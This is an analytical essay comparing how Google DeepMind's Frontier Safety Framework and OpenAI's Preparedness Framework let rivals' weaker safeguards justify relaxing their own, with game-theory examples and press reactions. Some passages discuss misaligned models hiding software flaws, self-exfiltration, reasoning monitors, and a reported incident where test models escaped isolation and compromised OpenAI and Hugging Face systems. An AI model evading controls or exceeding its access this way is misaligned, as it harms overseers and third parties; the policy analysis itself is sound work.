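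### Which safeguards the argument fits

The argument best fits protection against theft, for the reasons in the example. But Google DeepMind expects the same security measures to also stop people from altering a model's weights and to guard against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. If someone tampered with Gemini, its users would suffer however well OpenAI or Anthropic protected its own models, so Google gets most of the benefit of preventing tampering even if it acts alone.

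The argument applies differently to filters against misuse, because switching to another company's chatbot takes a few minutes, whereas stealing weights may take months and a team of experts. A determined criminal can therefore find the most permissive public model more reliably than a thief can find the least secure data centre. If that model is as capable as Gemini, Google's refusals will not delay the criminal for long.

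Many people who ask for dangerous help are less methodical than that. An angry teenager who asks Gemini for help with a poison may give up after a refusal, and Google may close the account or alert the police. Google's filters also withhold any dangerous help that Gemini could give and the permissive model couldn't. So Google's filters still have some value when a rival's are weaker. How much depends on how many people would bother to switch and how much capability they would lose by switching.

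The collective-action argument applies least well to safeguards against misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Suppose Google uses a model to write the software that protects its data centres, and the model hides a flaw in it. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might catch this. Such an accident could happen even if all of Google's rivals were careful, and their carelessness would not make the monitor less useful in preventing it.

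In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said that dealing with this risk required safeguards on every AI system with critical capabilities. Complete protection would require that, but it does not follow that one company's safeguards achieve little. If accidents at different companies do separate harm, Google gets the full benefit of preventing its own. The arithmetic of the theft example applies only if one accident would be so bad that a second could add no further harm, as with a permanent loss of human control over AI. In that case, the benefit of Google's safeguards would be smaller while other companies did nothing, but still above zero.

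The current edition broadly follows this division. Google DeepMind's list of factors it may consider when judging a released model's safeguards includes other companies' public models for misuse risks, but the corresponding list for AI research and misalignment omits them. For security, it allows the comparison in both areas, which makes sense for theft but much less for a model that might copy itself to outside systems.

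The collective-action case cannot justify all of the warning in version 2.0, because the warning also covered testing, which is just as useful to a company that does it alone.

### Promises to act if others do

A company that cannot solve a problem alone can act anyway, do nothing, or promise to act if others do. Game theorists have studied such promises closely, and their results show what Google's warning would have needed to encourage cooperation.

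Askell and colleagues described the basic choice with a table of payoffs. Suppose that two companies each gain 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets nothing and the other gets 8. A company should then be careful if it thinks the chance that the other will be careful is more than two in three. Anything that reduces the loss from being careful alone makes cooperation easier. For example, if the lone careful company got 2 instead of nothing, the threshold would fall to one in two. But if a careless company could gain 12 when the other was careful, it would gain more by being careless whatever the other did, so greater trust would not help.

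An assurance problem, in which each company wants to cooperate as long as the other does, is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by being careless whatever the other does. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares coordination failures in several fields, suggests that AI governance may be an assurance problem. It also lists two obstacles: software is hard to verify, and there is no global authority to enforce an agreement.

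The five developers in the theft example could be in either position. Suppose each considers strong security worthwhile if adopting it lowers society's yearly risk by at least 10 points. Nobody will go first or second, because the first developer would lower the risk by only 7 points and the second by only 9. But once two have acted, the third would lower it by 11, and the remaining two have even stronger reasons to follow. When all five have strong security, none wants to drop out, because each is preventing 17 points of risk. A promise by Google to act if two others did would be valuable in this case. If the developers instead required a reduction of 20 points, no such promise would be enough, and only a law or other outside pressure could change their behaviour.

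*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies games in which each player promises in advance to follow a rule that sets its own effort for every possible effort by the others. A smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, could make such a promise binding. In weakest-link games, the best rule is to match the lowest effort among the other players, which means never providing more protection than any of them. This rule does at least as well as any other even when cooperation is risky because the gains are small compared with the effort required, provided that nobody responds to greater effort by doing less.

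Companies cannot use a computer program to bind themselves to a security level, so they need another reason to keep their word. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied whether the fear of a renewed race could be that reason. The question was topical because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities to let safety research catch up. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was among the industry leaders who supported the idea.

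In one model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both companies' profits. Both companies race when the danger is low. All-out racing cannot last when the danger is high, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

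One of their examples falls in this middle range. A leader that slows down alone against a rival that never stops racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced. On the same assumptions, two companies that start level, just at the limit of what safety research can handle, would each earn about 16% more if both held back than if both raced. They can sustain that restraint if each promises to hold back as long as the other does, and to race for good if the other breaks the agreement.

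The threat works only if each company finds out soon enough that the other has cheated. A company that can hide its new models for a long time may build up a lead worth more to it than continued mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh found that, in the middle range, cooperation fails if detection takes longer than a certain time. This is a serious problem for promises about security, which is even harder for outsiders to observe than capabilities.

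Vague wording also makes cooperation harder. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, ran laboratory experiments in which a group received a benefit only if contributions reached a threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold was particularly harmful under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for one low contributor. Askell and colleagues raised a related problem with agreements between AI companies. If the terms are unclear, there is no clear line between keeping the agreement and breaking it, so the other companies do not know when to respond.

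A promise of this kind therefore has to be public and precise enough for others to check whether its condition has been met. Google's warning in version 2.0 was public but too vague to check. A rival that wanted Google to adopt level 4 could not have told from the warning what it had to do first. Although the warning protected Google from having to act alone, it gave other companies little reason to act with Google.

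A more useful version might name a security level, a number of developers and a date. Google could promise, for example, to reach level 4 within six months of two other developers signing the same promise, with outside auditors confirming each company's progress. Because the deadline would run from the signatures, companies would not all be waiting for someone else to finish the work first. Company policies can include such terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

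AI companies can learn something about checking compliance from older industries. Askell and colleagues contrasted the American nuclear power industry, whose own organization inspects plants, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. Any agreement between AI companies would also have to stay within competition law, which limits what rivals may agree to.

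Askell and colleagues recommended that companies open themselves to scrutiny in small steps, each in response to a step by the others, because this leaves less to gain from cheating at any one stage. Google could let an outside auditor confirm that it meets level 3, publish the result without the details that would help a thief, and invite its rivals to do the same before anyone pays for level 4. If none did, Google would have lost little and would have better evidence than it has now that the others were unwilling.

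## The case that the wording lets Google relax its safeguards

The industry clause describes how much good Google's safeguards can do, and since September 2025 it has not included anything about whether Google will adopt them. The case that Google has left itself room to do less therefore depends mainly on the comparison criteria, which Google applies when it decides whether to release a model and how well to guard its weights.

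### What the criteria allow

In the current edition, Google sets two conditions for accepting the remaining risk from a model that has reached a critical capability level for misuse, one for deployment mitigations and one for security.

To meet the deployment condition, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind says this judgment may take into account the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are about as capable and "have few mitigations", it says, its own release probably adds little risk. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore make it easier for Google to approve a model.

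Google describes this comparison again, slightly differently, in its procedure for assessing safeguards. The example there is another company's public model at the same capability level, with safeguards that prevent misuse less effectively than Google's. The shorter version requires only that the other company's safeguards be poor, not that Google's be better.

To meet the security condition, Google must either protect the model's weights at the recommended level or "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate. One possible reason for that assessment is that its measures "match or exceed" those protecting other models of comparable ability or risk. For example, Google recommends level 2+ for a model that gives serious help with cyber attacks, but if a rival protects an equally capable model at level 2, Google could cite that as a reason to accept level 2 for its own.

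Google can also lower the recommendation itself, for example if a model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security, because higher security would then have only a limited marginal benefit. But a limited benefit can still be worth having. In the earlier example of five developers, Google cut the yearly risk of theft by 7 percentage points even though all the others had weak security.

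Google's example of a reason to lower the recommendation includes only publicly available models. The matching test isn't limited to public models, so a rival's unreleased model could count, and on a literal reading so could another of Google's own models. Outsiders would find it very hard to check a comparison with a model they cannot use.

The criteria differ between misuse and AI research, and between critical capability levels and the lower, tracked ones.

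| Threshold | Other companies' deployment safeguards | Other companies' security |
|---|---|---|
| Critical levels for misuse | Count | Counts |
| Tracked level for weapons | Count | Counts, with no recommended level to fall back on |
| Critical levels for AI research | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Tracked level for evading oversight | Not mentioned | Counts, with no recommended level to fall back on |

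Google DeepMind seems to have deliberately left rivals' models out of the acceptance conditions, the assessment procedure and the glossary's description of a safety case for AI research, since it includes them in all three places for misuse. It could still consider them for AI research, because it introduces each list with "such as" or a similar phrase. It will also approve a release in this area if the "increase in likelihood of harm" is acceptable, but it doesn't explain what it measures the increase against. If the baseline is a world that already contains a rival's poorly safeguarded model, that model would still affect the decision.

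The objection is more serious because the security comparison applies fully to AI research. Google recommends its highest security levels, 3 and 4, for models that can do this research, yet it could accept less on the grounds that other companies protect similar models no better, as it could with a cyber model. It could do so even though the comparison is poorly suited to the risks of tampering and of a model copying itself elsewhere.

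### How the criteria changed between editions

Google had nothing to relax in the first edition, because it had not yet decided which safeguards each capability level needed. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Google had not connected its safeguards to test results and had made no advance commitments about safety practices.

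Google added recommended security levels in version 2.0, along with the first comparison with rivals. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, thought the levels were low and described the edition as "not very commitment-y". In support, he quoted, among other passages, Google's statement that it might adjust the levels if its understanding of the risks changed. He thought the section on deployment mitigations might be firmer. That section contained no comparison with rivals at the time, and it required a safety case that took into account factors such as the likelihood and consequences of misuse.

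In that edition, Google DeepMind wrote that it might lower a recommended security level if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, it replaced this harm-based comparison with a comparison to public models that had weaker security.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a rival guards its public model poorly, and criminals steal it and use it to shut down a hospital network. The version 2.0 example would no longer apply, because the model has contributed to severe harm, but the version 3.0 example still would, because the rival's security is weaker. Now suppose the rival guards its model well and nobody has come to harm. Google could cite the version 2.0 example, but not the version 3.0 example, to lower its own security.

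So Google changed what the comparison is evidence for, as well as loosening the test. A long record without harm suggests that the capability is less dangerous than Google had feared, although the word "demonstrably" would exclude harm that nobody could trace to a model. Weak security elsewhere suggests only that thieves may be able to get the capability from someone else, and is no evidence of how dangerous it is. Google also dropped the word "empirical" from its "empirical understanding" of the risks, which fits a test that no longer depends on whether harm has occurred.

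| Provision | 2.0 (Feb 2025) | 3.0 (Sept 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' public models count when Google judges a release for misuse risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Example of a reason to lower recommended security | Similar models have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks | Similar public models have weaker security | Same as 3.0 |
| Security below the recommended level can count as adequate if it matches that of similar models | No separate provision | Yes | Yes, with a new reference to measures already in place |
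| List of conditions for accepting a risk | None | Examples only | No longer described as examples |

Version 3.0 was the first edition to let rivals' models count when Google judged a release and to include the matching test. It also removed the explicit warning that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on others. Someone defending Google can fairly call the combined change a narrowing, because the warning covered every protocol, including testing, while the criteria apply only after Google has tested a model and found that it needs protection. A critic can reply that the criteria are part of the rules for approving a release, whereas the warning was a vague remark in an overview.

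*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the organisation SaferAI, lowered Google's score for defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because version 3.0 allowed a comparison with competitors to justify a release. The study slightly overstated this point by putting the phrase "to justify deployment decisions" in quotation marks, when Google had not used those words and had made rivals' models only one consideration among several. It was right that version 2.0 had no such provision for releases. It also cautioned that a weaker public document may not mean weaker practice inside a company, and that outsiders cannot easily tell whether practice has weakened when the company doesn't explain its edits.

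Google dropped another safeguard from the text at the same time. In version 2.0, it said that if available measures might not be enough, it could respond by putting deployment or further development on hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention this option, though Google can still hold a model back because it requires an internal body to find the risk acceptable before a release.

Version 3.1 tightened the criteria in some ways and loosened them in others. In version 3.0, Google would accept a risk "if, for example," certain conditions held, so it could also have accepted a risk for other reasons. Google deleted "for example" in April 2026, which makes the conditions look like requirements. The deletion has little effect on the security condition, which still lets Google "otherwise assess" that its measures are adequate and still gives the reasons only as examples.

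In the same sentence, Google now refers to "mitigations already in place", but the grammar is ambiguous. Google may mean that its existing measures are adequate if they match those of other companies, in which case the addition changes little. Or it may mean that existing measures can be adequate without any comparison. The second reading would matter most if Google were the first to build a dangerous model, since there would be no similar model to compare against.

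### Three companies that match one another

The weakness of the matching test is easiest to see when several companies use it at once. This example comes from the framework's wording, not from a published critic.

Suppose Google and two rivals, B and C, each have a model that can automate AI research. Google recommends security level 4 for such models, but all three companies protect their weights at level 3. If all three follow Google's rule, each sees that its security matches that of the other two and accepts level 3 as adequate. None of them has to reach level 4 to comply with the rule. The same would be true if all three were at level 2.

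Google also does not specify which rival sets the standard when rivals' security levels differ. Suppose Google is now at level 4, rival B at level 3 and rival C at level 2. The table shows the lowest level each company could justify under two readings of the rule.

| Reading of the rule | Google (now at 4) | B (now at 3) | C (now at 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best-protected rival | 3 | 4 | 4 |
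| Match the worst-protected rival | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Under the stricter reading, B and C would have to rise to level 4 as long as Google stayed there. But Google could drop to level 3, the level of its best-protected rival, B. B would then already comply, and C would need to reach only level 3. Under the looser reading, Google could drop to level 2, B could follow, and C could stay where it was, although C would have to improve if it acted first. Under either reading, the leader can fall back to a rival's level, and nothing in the rule brings the group back up to level 4.

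The most important objection to this argument is that Google must still judge its security adequate, even if it matches a rival's. Google offers such a match only as an example of why its security might be adequate. A reviewer inside Google could decide that level 2 is reckless for a model that automates AI research, even if every other company uses that level.

The example also assumes that B and C have adopted the same rule. If B had promised to reach level 4 whatever happened, Google could no longer use B to justify level 3 under the stricter reading. The assumption is plausible, because SaferAI's study found that several companies' frameworks measure risk against competitors or make safeguards depend on what competitors do, though their rules differ in detail.

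The slide downwards would require a motive as well as permission. In every edition since 2.0, Google has written that its overall security "may commonly exceed" the levels it recommends, and where its security exceeds them, Google will never need the matching test. But the statement only describes what may often be true overall, so it does not commit Google to a level for any particular model.

Finally, the matching test does little damage once the industry has a good common standard, because Google's rivals would then be well protected. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that it wanted common standards, but the test preserves whatever level the industry has reached. If three companies were at level 4, the test would help keep them there only if each had some other reason not to be the first to drop below it.

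### When every release adds only a little

A different problem with the deployment comparison is that several small additions to risk can add up to a large one that no company takes responsibility for. This argument is also a reconstruction from the text.

Suppose a rival has released a model with weak filters, and criminals use it to carry out 40 serious cyber attacks a year. Google then releases an equally capable model with equally weak filters. Most of the criminals have no reason to switch, but some people find Google's model cheaper or easier to use, and the total rises to 44. Google can truthfully describe its marginal risk as four attacks a year.

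Once both models are public, the rival can make the same calculation. If it withdrew its model, most of its criminal customers would move to Google's, and there would still be 40 attacks. Each company therefore counts only four attacks as its own, which leaves 36 of the 44 that neither counts. Both could prevent nearly all 44 by improving their filters together, but each has a reason not to when it compares its safeguards with the other's weak ones. If ten more companies released similar models and each added four attacks, the total would reach 84, even though no single release would have looked very dangerous.

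Marginal risk is still worth considering. Google's decision determines whether the four attacks happen, at least in the short term. If Google withheld its model, the other 40 would still happen, and companies could not use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. A rule that ignored rivals completely could give up large benefits for a very small gain in safety.

SaferAI's study warns that when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for others that measure themselves against it, and cites researchers who fear a collective weakening over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped found, replied in the study that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. The study concludes that companies may need some way to coordinate.

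The study is less accurate when it says Google judges its critical capability levels relative to "widely available" models. That phrase comes from version 2.0's passage on adjusting security. For misuse, Google DeepMind measures the levels against a world without generative AI. Meta's threshold, by contrast, applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Google was less consistent in version 2.0, when it measured help with severe cyber attacks against what attackers could do with 2024 AI tools.

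A model that reaches a critical level still needs a safety case, however careless other companies have been. Comparing it with a rival's model can make the review easier to pass. But if the case rested mainly on the rival's weak filters, a reviewer could ask how many people used the rival's model for harm and whether they would switch to Google's.

### What the criteria leave out

Google has not precisely defined what another company must do before the comparison applies. For a release, the other model must be public and similarly capable, but Google does not specify how similar, on which tests, or how few safeguards count as "few". It also does not require the model to have been available for any minimum time. A rival might release a badly protected model on Monday and fix its safeguards on Friday. If Google approved its own model on Wednesday because of that comparison, its model might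 stay available for years after the rival's was fixed.

Google has only a general provision for revising assessments after release, when it hopes to detect "substantial changes that invalidate our risk assessment". A rival's improvement could be one of those changes, but Google does not mention it. SaferAI's study found that in version 3.0 Google had weakened its promise to revisit safety cases. Google had previously said it "will" update them, but in version 3.0 it said it "may" do so if monitoring showed a need.

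The criteria also set no minimum. Google could have said that comparison with other companies would never justify security more than one level below the recommendation, or below level 3 for any model that can automate AI research. In the example of the three companies, a minimum of level 3 would stop the decline at that level under both readings, and C would have to improve. The tracked levels need a minimum even more, because Google has not recommended a security level for them. If a model can evade basic oversight, Google can judge its security for that model adequate because it matches other companies' security, without first explaining why it fell short of a recommendation.

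Nobody outside Google has to check the comparison. SaferAI's study gave Google 10% for external audit, based on version 3.0, compared with 75% for Anthropic and 90% for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that promises an outside audit every year. The scores measure what companies have promised in public, and Google may do more than it promises. For example, Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon covers independent external safety testing, with a separate part on weapons. But testing what Gemini can do does not show whether a rival's model is as capable or how well the rival protects it.

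The GovAI commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the same general weakness without discussing the comparison criteria. It praised the higher security standard and described Google as committing to it, but objected that the framework relies on internal judgement and does not specify when outside experts will take part or what information they will receive. The matching test adds to that concern, because Google can use its own judgement to accept less than the standard the commentary praised.

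The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, concluded that the industry's safety frameworks "have weak teeth". It listed Google DeepMind among five companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks, but found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. When all three are missing, a company can more easily misuse a comparison with its rivals, because no named person has to defend the result or keep it within a numerical limit.

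Google also does not have to tell the public when it relies on a comparison. It aims to inform governments only about an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and a comparison might be the reason Google concludes that its model adds no material risk. The public would then see the release, and perhaps a statement that the risk was acceptable, without learning that the judgement depended on another company's poor safeguards.

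Other companies have shown that it is possible to give notice when relaxing safeguards. OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any adjustment it made under its clause about competitors. SaferAI's study reports that an earlier Anthropic policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add only a little risk. Anthropic said that if it did this, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

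Stein-Perlman, who found few commitments in version 2.0, does not think that a responsible developer should pause on its own. He wants such a developer to discuss the costs and benefits of its options and explain what it would do in different circumstances. When a release depends on a comparison with another model, Google could partly do this by publishing that model's name, the date of the comparison and the safeguards Google would have required if that model had not existed.

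## How OpenAI's competitor-release clause differs

In April 2025, two months after Google DeepMind warned that it might not adopt its own protocols unless others did, OpenAI added a clause about competitors' releases to its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Google's framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, summarized the clause. If another frontier developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI might adjust its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

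The full clause is in a section on marginal risk in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and differs from the announcement in a few important ways.

### What OpenAI would be relaxing

OpenAI tracks three dangerous abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyber attacks, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with Critical capability could open a new route to such harm that has no ready precedent.

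OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and security controls while it develops one. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what protection a Critical model would need. It said it would halt further development of any such model until it had done so.

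These defaults are firmer than Google's. Google recommends security levels and chooses its deployment mitigations case by case, while OpenAI describes its safeguards as requirements. But OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so the clause let it lower requirements that it had not yet had to meet.

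### The trigger and the conditions

The announcement mentions only a rival's release. Under the full clause, another company need only "develop or release" a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. Including development makes sense for theft, since unreleased models can be stolen too. It also makes the trigger harder to check, because OpenAI will rarely know much about a competitor's unreleased models or how well the competitor guards them.

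OpenAI reasons that such a system could significantly raise the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Google's reasoning for its industry clause is similar, but its warning in version 2.0 did not require any particular event. Google could have cited only the absence of similar protocols elsewhere, whereas OpenAI must point to something a rival has done and "rigorously confirm" it.

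OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", so a rival carelessly releasing a model that helped with biological weapons would not let OpenAI weaken its protection against cyber attacks. But the clause does not require the rival's model to be as capable as OpenAI's. Read literally, it would let OpenAI respond to a rival's High model by relaxing the safeguards on a much stronger model of its own.

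The condition about overall risk should prevent this, and it could be very hard to meet. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask OpenAI's model for help with a cyber attack, and its filters stop 950 of them. Nine in ten of those blocked then try an equally capable rival, whose filters stop 60% of them. The rival helps 342 people and OpenAI's model helps 50, for a total of 392. If OpenAI weakened its filters to stop only 700 people, the total would rise to 552. OpenAI's filters would still be better than the rival's, but OpenAI could hardly describe a 40% rise as no meaningful increase in risk.

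If the rival had no filters, the same change would raise the total only from 905 to 930, because most of the people OpenAI turned away were already getting help elsewhere. OpenAI could make a reasonable case for the change, though 25 more people a month would get help. The condition therefore allows a large adjustment mainly when a similar model is easily available with almost no protection. OpenAI has not specified how large an increase would be "meaningful", and it would estimate the increase itself.

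Public acknowledgement is a simpler condition. OpenAI would not have to name the rival or list the safeguards it had relaxed, but it would have to admit that it had lowered its requirements, and customers and regulators could then ask why. The condition may even discourage other developers from skimping on safeguards to gain an advantage, since they would know that OpenAI could follow and that its announcement would draw attention to whoever did so first.

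Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It also promises to share information to validate this claim, a promise the announcement left out. The word "keep" suggests a continuing duty. If OpenAI relaxed its filters so that they stopped 70% of dangerous requests, and the rival's filters then improved from 60% to 80%, OpenAI would have to tighten its filters again.

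This minimum avoids the weakness of Google's matching test. In the earlier example, three companies guarded their weights at levels 4, 3 and 2, and the leader could drop to a rival's level. Under OpenAI's rule, the company at level 4 could cite the one at level 2 but drop only to level 3. The company at level 3 could not drop without losing its margin over the company at level 2, which could not use the rule because no company was less careful. The minimum still depends on the conduct of the rival a company cites. If the company at level 2 ignored the rule and dropped to level 1, the other two could drop to level 2.

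Two companies with different kinds of safeguards could also each sincerely believe that its own were more protective, and both could then relax them. An independent comparison would make this much less likely, but OpenAI has promised only to share information and has not said with whom.

### Google's wording and OpenAI's, point by point

The comparison is easier to follow if Google's deleted warning and its current comparison criteria are kept apart.

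| Question | Google's warning, February to September 2025 | Google's current comparison criteria | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off? | Other organisations not adopting similar protocols | Another model of similar capability or risk, with protection no better than Google's | A rival developing or releasing a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
| What can change? | Any protocol in the framework, including testing | Deployment mitigations for misuse, and security for all thresholds | Required safeguards in the same capability area |
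| Who verifies? | Nobody named | Google | OpenAI, which must "rigorously confirm" the event |
| Must the company tell the public? | No | No | Yes |
| What minimum remains? | None | No fixed minimum, but Google must find the risk acceptable or the security adequate | More protection than the rival has, and no meaningful rise in overall risk |
| Do safeguards start in place? | Google might never adopt them | Google can accept a model whose security never reached the recommended level | Requirements apply until OpenAI adjusts them |

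The second row doesn't show that the scope of OpenAI's clause is uncertain. OpenAI sometimes lists safeguards and security controls separately, but elsewhere uses "safeguards" for both, so the clause probably covers protection against theft as well as misuse. It could also cover monitoring for misaligned models, though a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to monitor less. Google leaves rivals out of its deployment criteria for AI research. OpenAI makes no such exception, so it relies on the overall-risk condition to rule out bad uses of the clause. For example, if OpenAI stopped checking whether its own model was sabotaging its research, the danger would add to any from the rival's model.

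In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's clause gave readers far more to hold the company to than Google's warning did. Google's warning was less direct, but it was broader and had no conditions. Many people find OpenAI's clause more alarming, which is understandable because OpenAI states openly that it may lower its requirements. Google's current criteria are narrower than its old warning, but Google still does not have to announce that it has used them or keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it cites.

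### An easier route in the same framework

Another passage makes the comparison less favourable to OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards, must decide whether those planned for a model are sufficient. OpenAI says the group should base this decision partly on "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence about their safeguards.

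None of the clause's conditions applies to this review. Suppose the group would normally want a cyber model's filters to stop 95% of dangerous requests. If a careless rival has already raised the baseline risk, the group might decide that 80% is sufficient. OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment, because the formal requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk would be the same and only the group's view of what was sufficient would have changed.

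This is much like Google's comparison for deployment mitigations, and it means OpenAI's four conditions constrain the company less than they seem to. On a charitable reading, OpenAI uses the ordinary review to estimate risk and the clause to lower a standard, but it has not explained how it separates the two.

OpenAI's comparison still has some advantages over Google's. OpenAI considers only models that other companies have deployed, while Google's security comparison can include unreleased ones. OpenAI also identifies who makes the decision. The group gives its recommendation to the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees the process. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning, though it may redact or summarize it where necessary. An outsider is therefore more likely to learn that a comparison influenced a release, though this isn't guaranteed.

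### The reaction in April 2025

The press reported the clause alongside several other changes. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, an article for Fortune, led with OpenAI's decision to stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. They also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The article made the clause sound simpler than it is. A rival's release alone does not permit OpenAI to do anything, but the article quoted the clause's first sentence without its conditions.

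Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused the companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable AI despite admitting the risks. The article presented this as criticism of the clause, but Tegmark was commenting on the race in general, not on whether the conditions would work.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, responded more directly that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and showed that nothing OpenAI said about safety was "carved in stone". He thought competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid such a race when it promised to stay more careful than any rival it cited. That promise partly answers Marcus's objection, since it prevents OpenAI from using the clause to become the least careful company, but OpenAI could still move much closer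 to that company's level.

Others quoted in the article were less hostile to the new edition. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring safety tests for fine-tuned models (existing models with extra training), but he was happy overall to see an update. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology valued the openness but worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models came close to posing them.

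The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned one condition, that overall risk should not increase. It also noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

Google's warning seems to have attracted much less attention, although it contained fewer limits. This is probably partly because OpenAI put its clause in the announcement, in a sentence that a journalist could quote, while Google left its warning out of the announcement and wrote abstractly about organisations and protocols. Expectations may also have mattered. Goldman and Kahn contrasted OpenAI's new rules with its earlier promise not to release any model above "medium risk", so readers could see the clause as a retreat, whereas Google's first edition had few specific safeguards to retreat from.

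### The clause in 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked the clause, and it promised to acknowledge any such use. But it could compare itself with rivals during its ordinary review without disclosing that, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that rivals' conduct has never influenced a release.

OpenAI tested a new model called Astra in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber attacks. No earlier OpenAI model had exceeded High in this area. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards by restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, adding protection for the model's weights, and pausing internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also began to monitor Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, including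 during training. The announcement did not mention competitors.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. That overhead could have led OpenAI to look for a less careful rival to justify doing less, but it gave no sign of doing so. The clause may not have helped with Astra anyway, since OpenAI would have had nothing to cite if no rival had a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

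The breach in Constantin's title also shows the limits of arguments about rivals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. Better safeguards at other laboratories would not have prevented this accident.

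The clause remained in place after the episode, at least for a time. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards. The company linked this judgement to the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which contains the clause. But OpenAI had already begun to rewrite that framework, as Constantin reported on 18 August.

It is unclear whether the clause will survive the rewriting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI was working on a framework to formalise such practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, organises the company's protections by stage,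 from isolated test environments during research to defences against misuse after release. A rule about competitors could fit this system, but OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival's conduct could excuse a gap in the documentation for a training run. The case for allowing this is weak, because many of the dangers during training come from the developer's own model.

OpenAI's separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. It has no competitor-release clause. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards. OpenAI considers market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" when it assesses risk, so other companies' products can affect the assessment, but the framework does not let OpenAI lower a requirement because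 of them.

OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside this document, including for practices that go beyond the law. The clause therefore seems to let OpenAI relax only its voluntary safeguards, since a company cannot waive its legal duties because a competitor is careless. Google, by contrast, appears to use one document for both purposes, so its comparison criteria are part of the text it offers to regulators.

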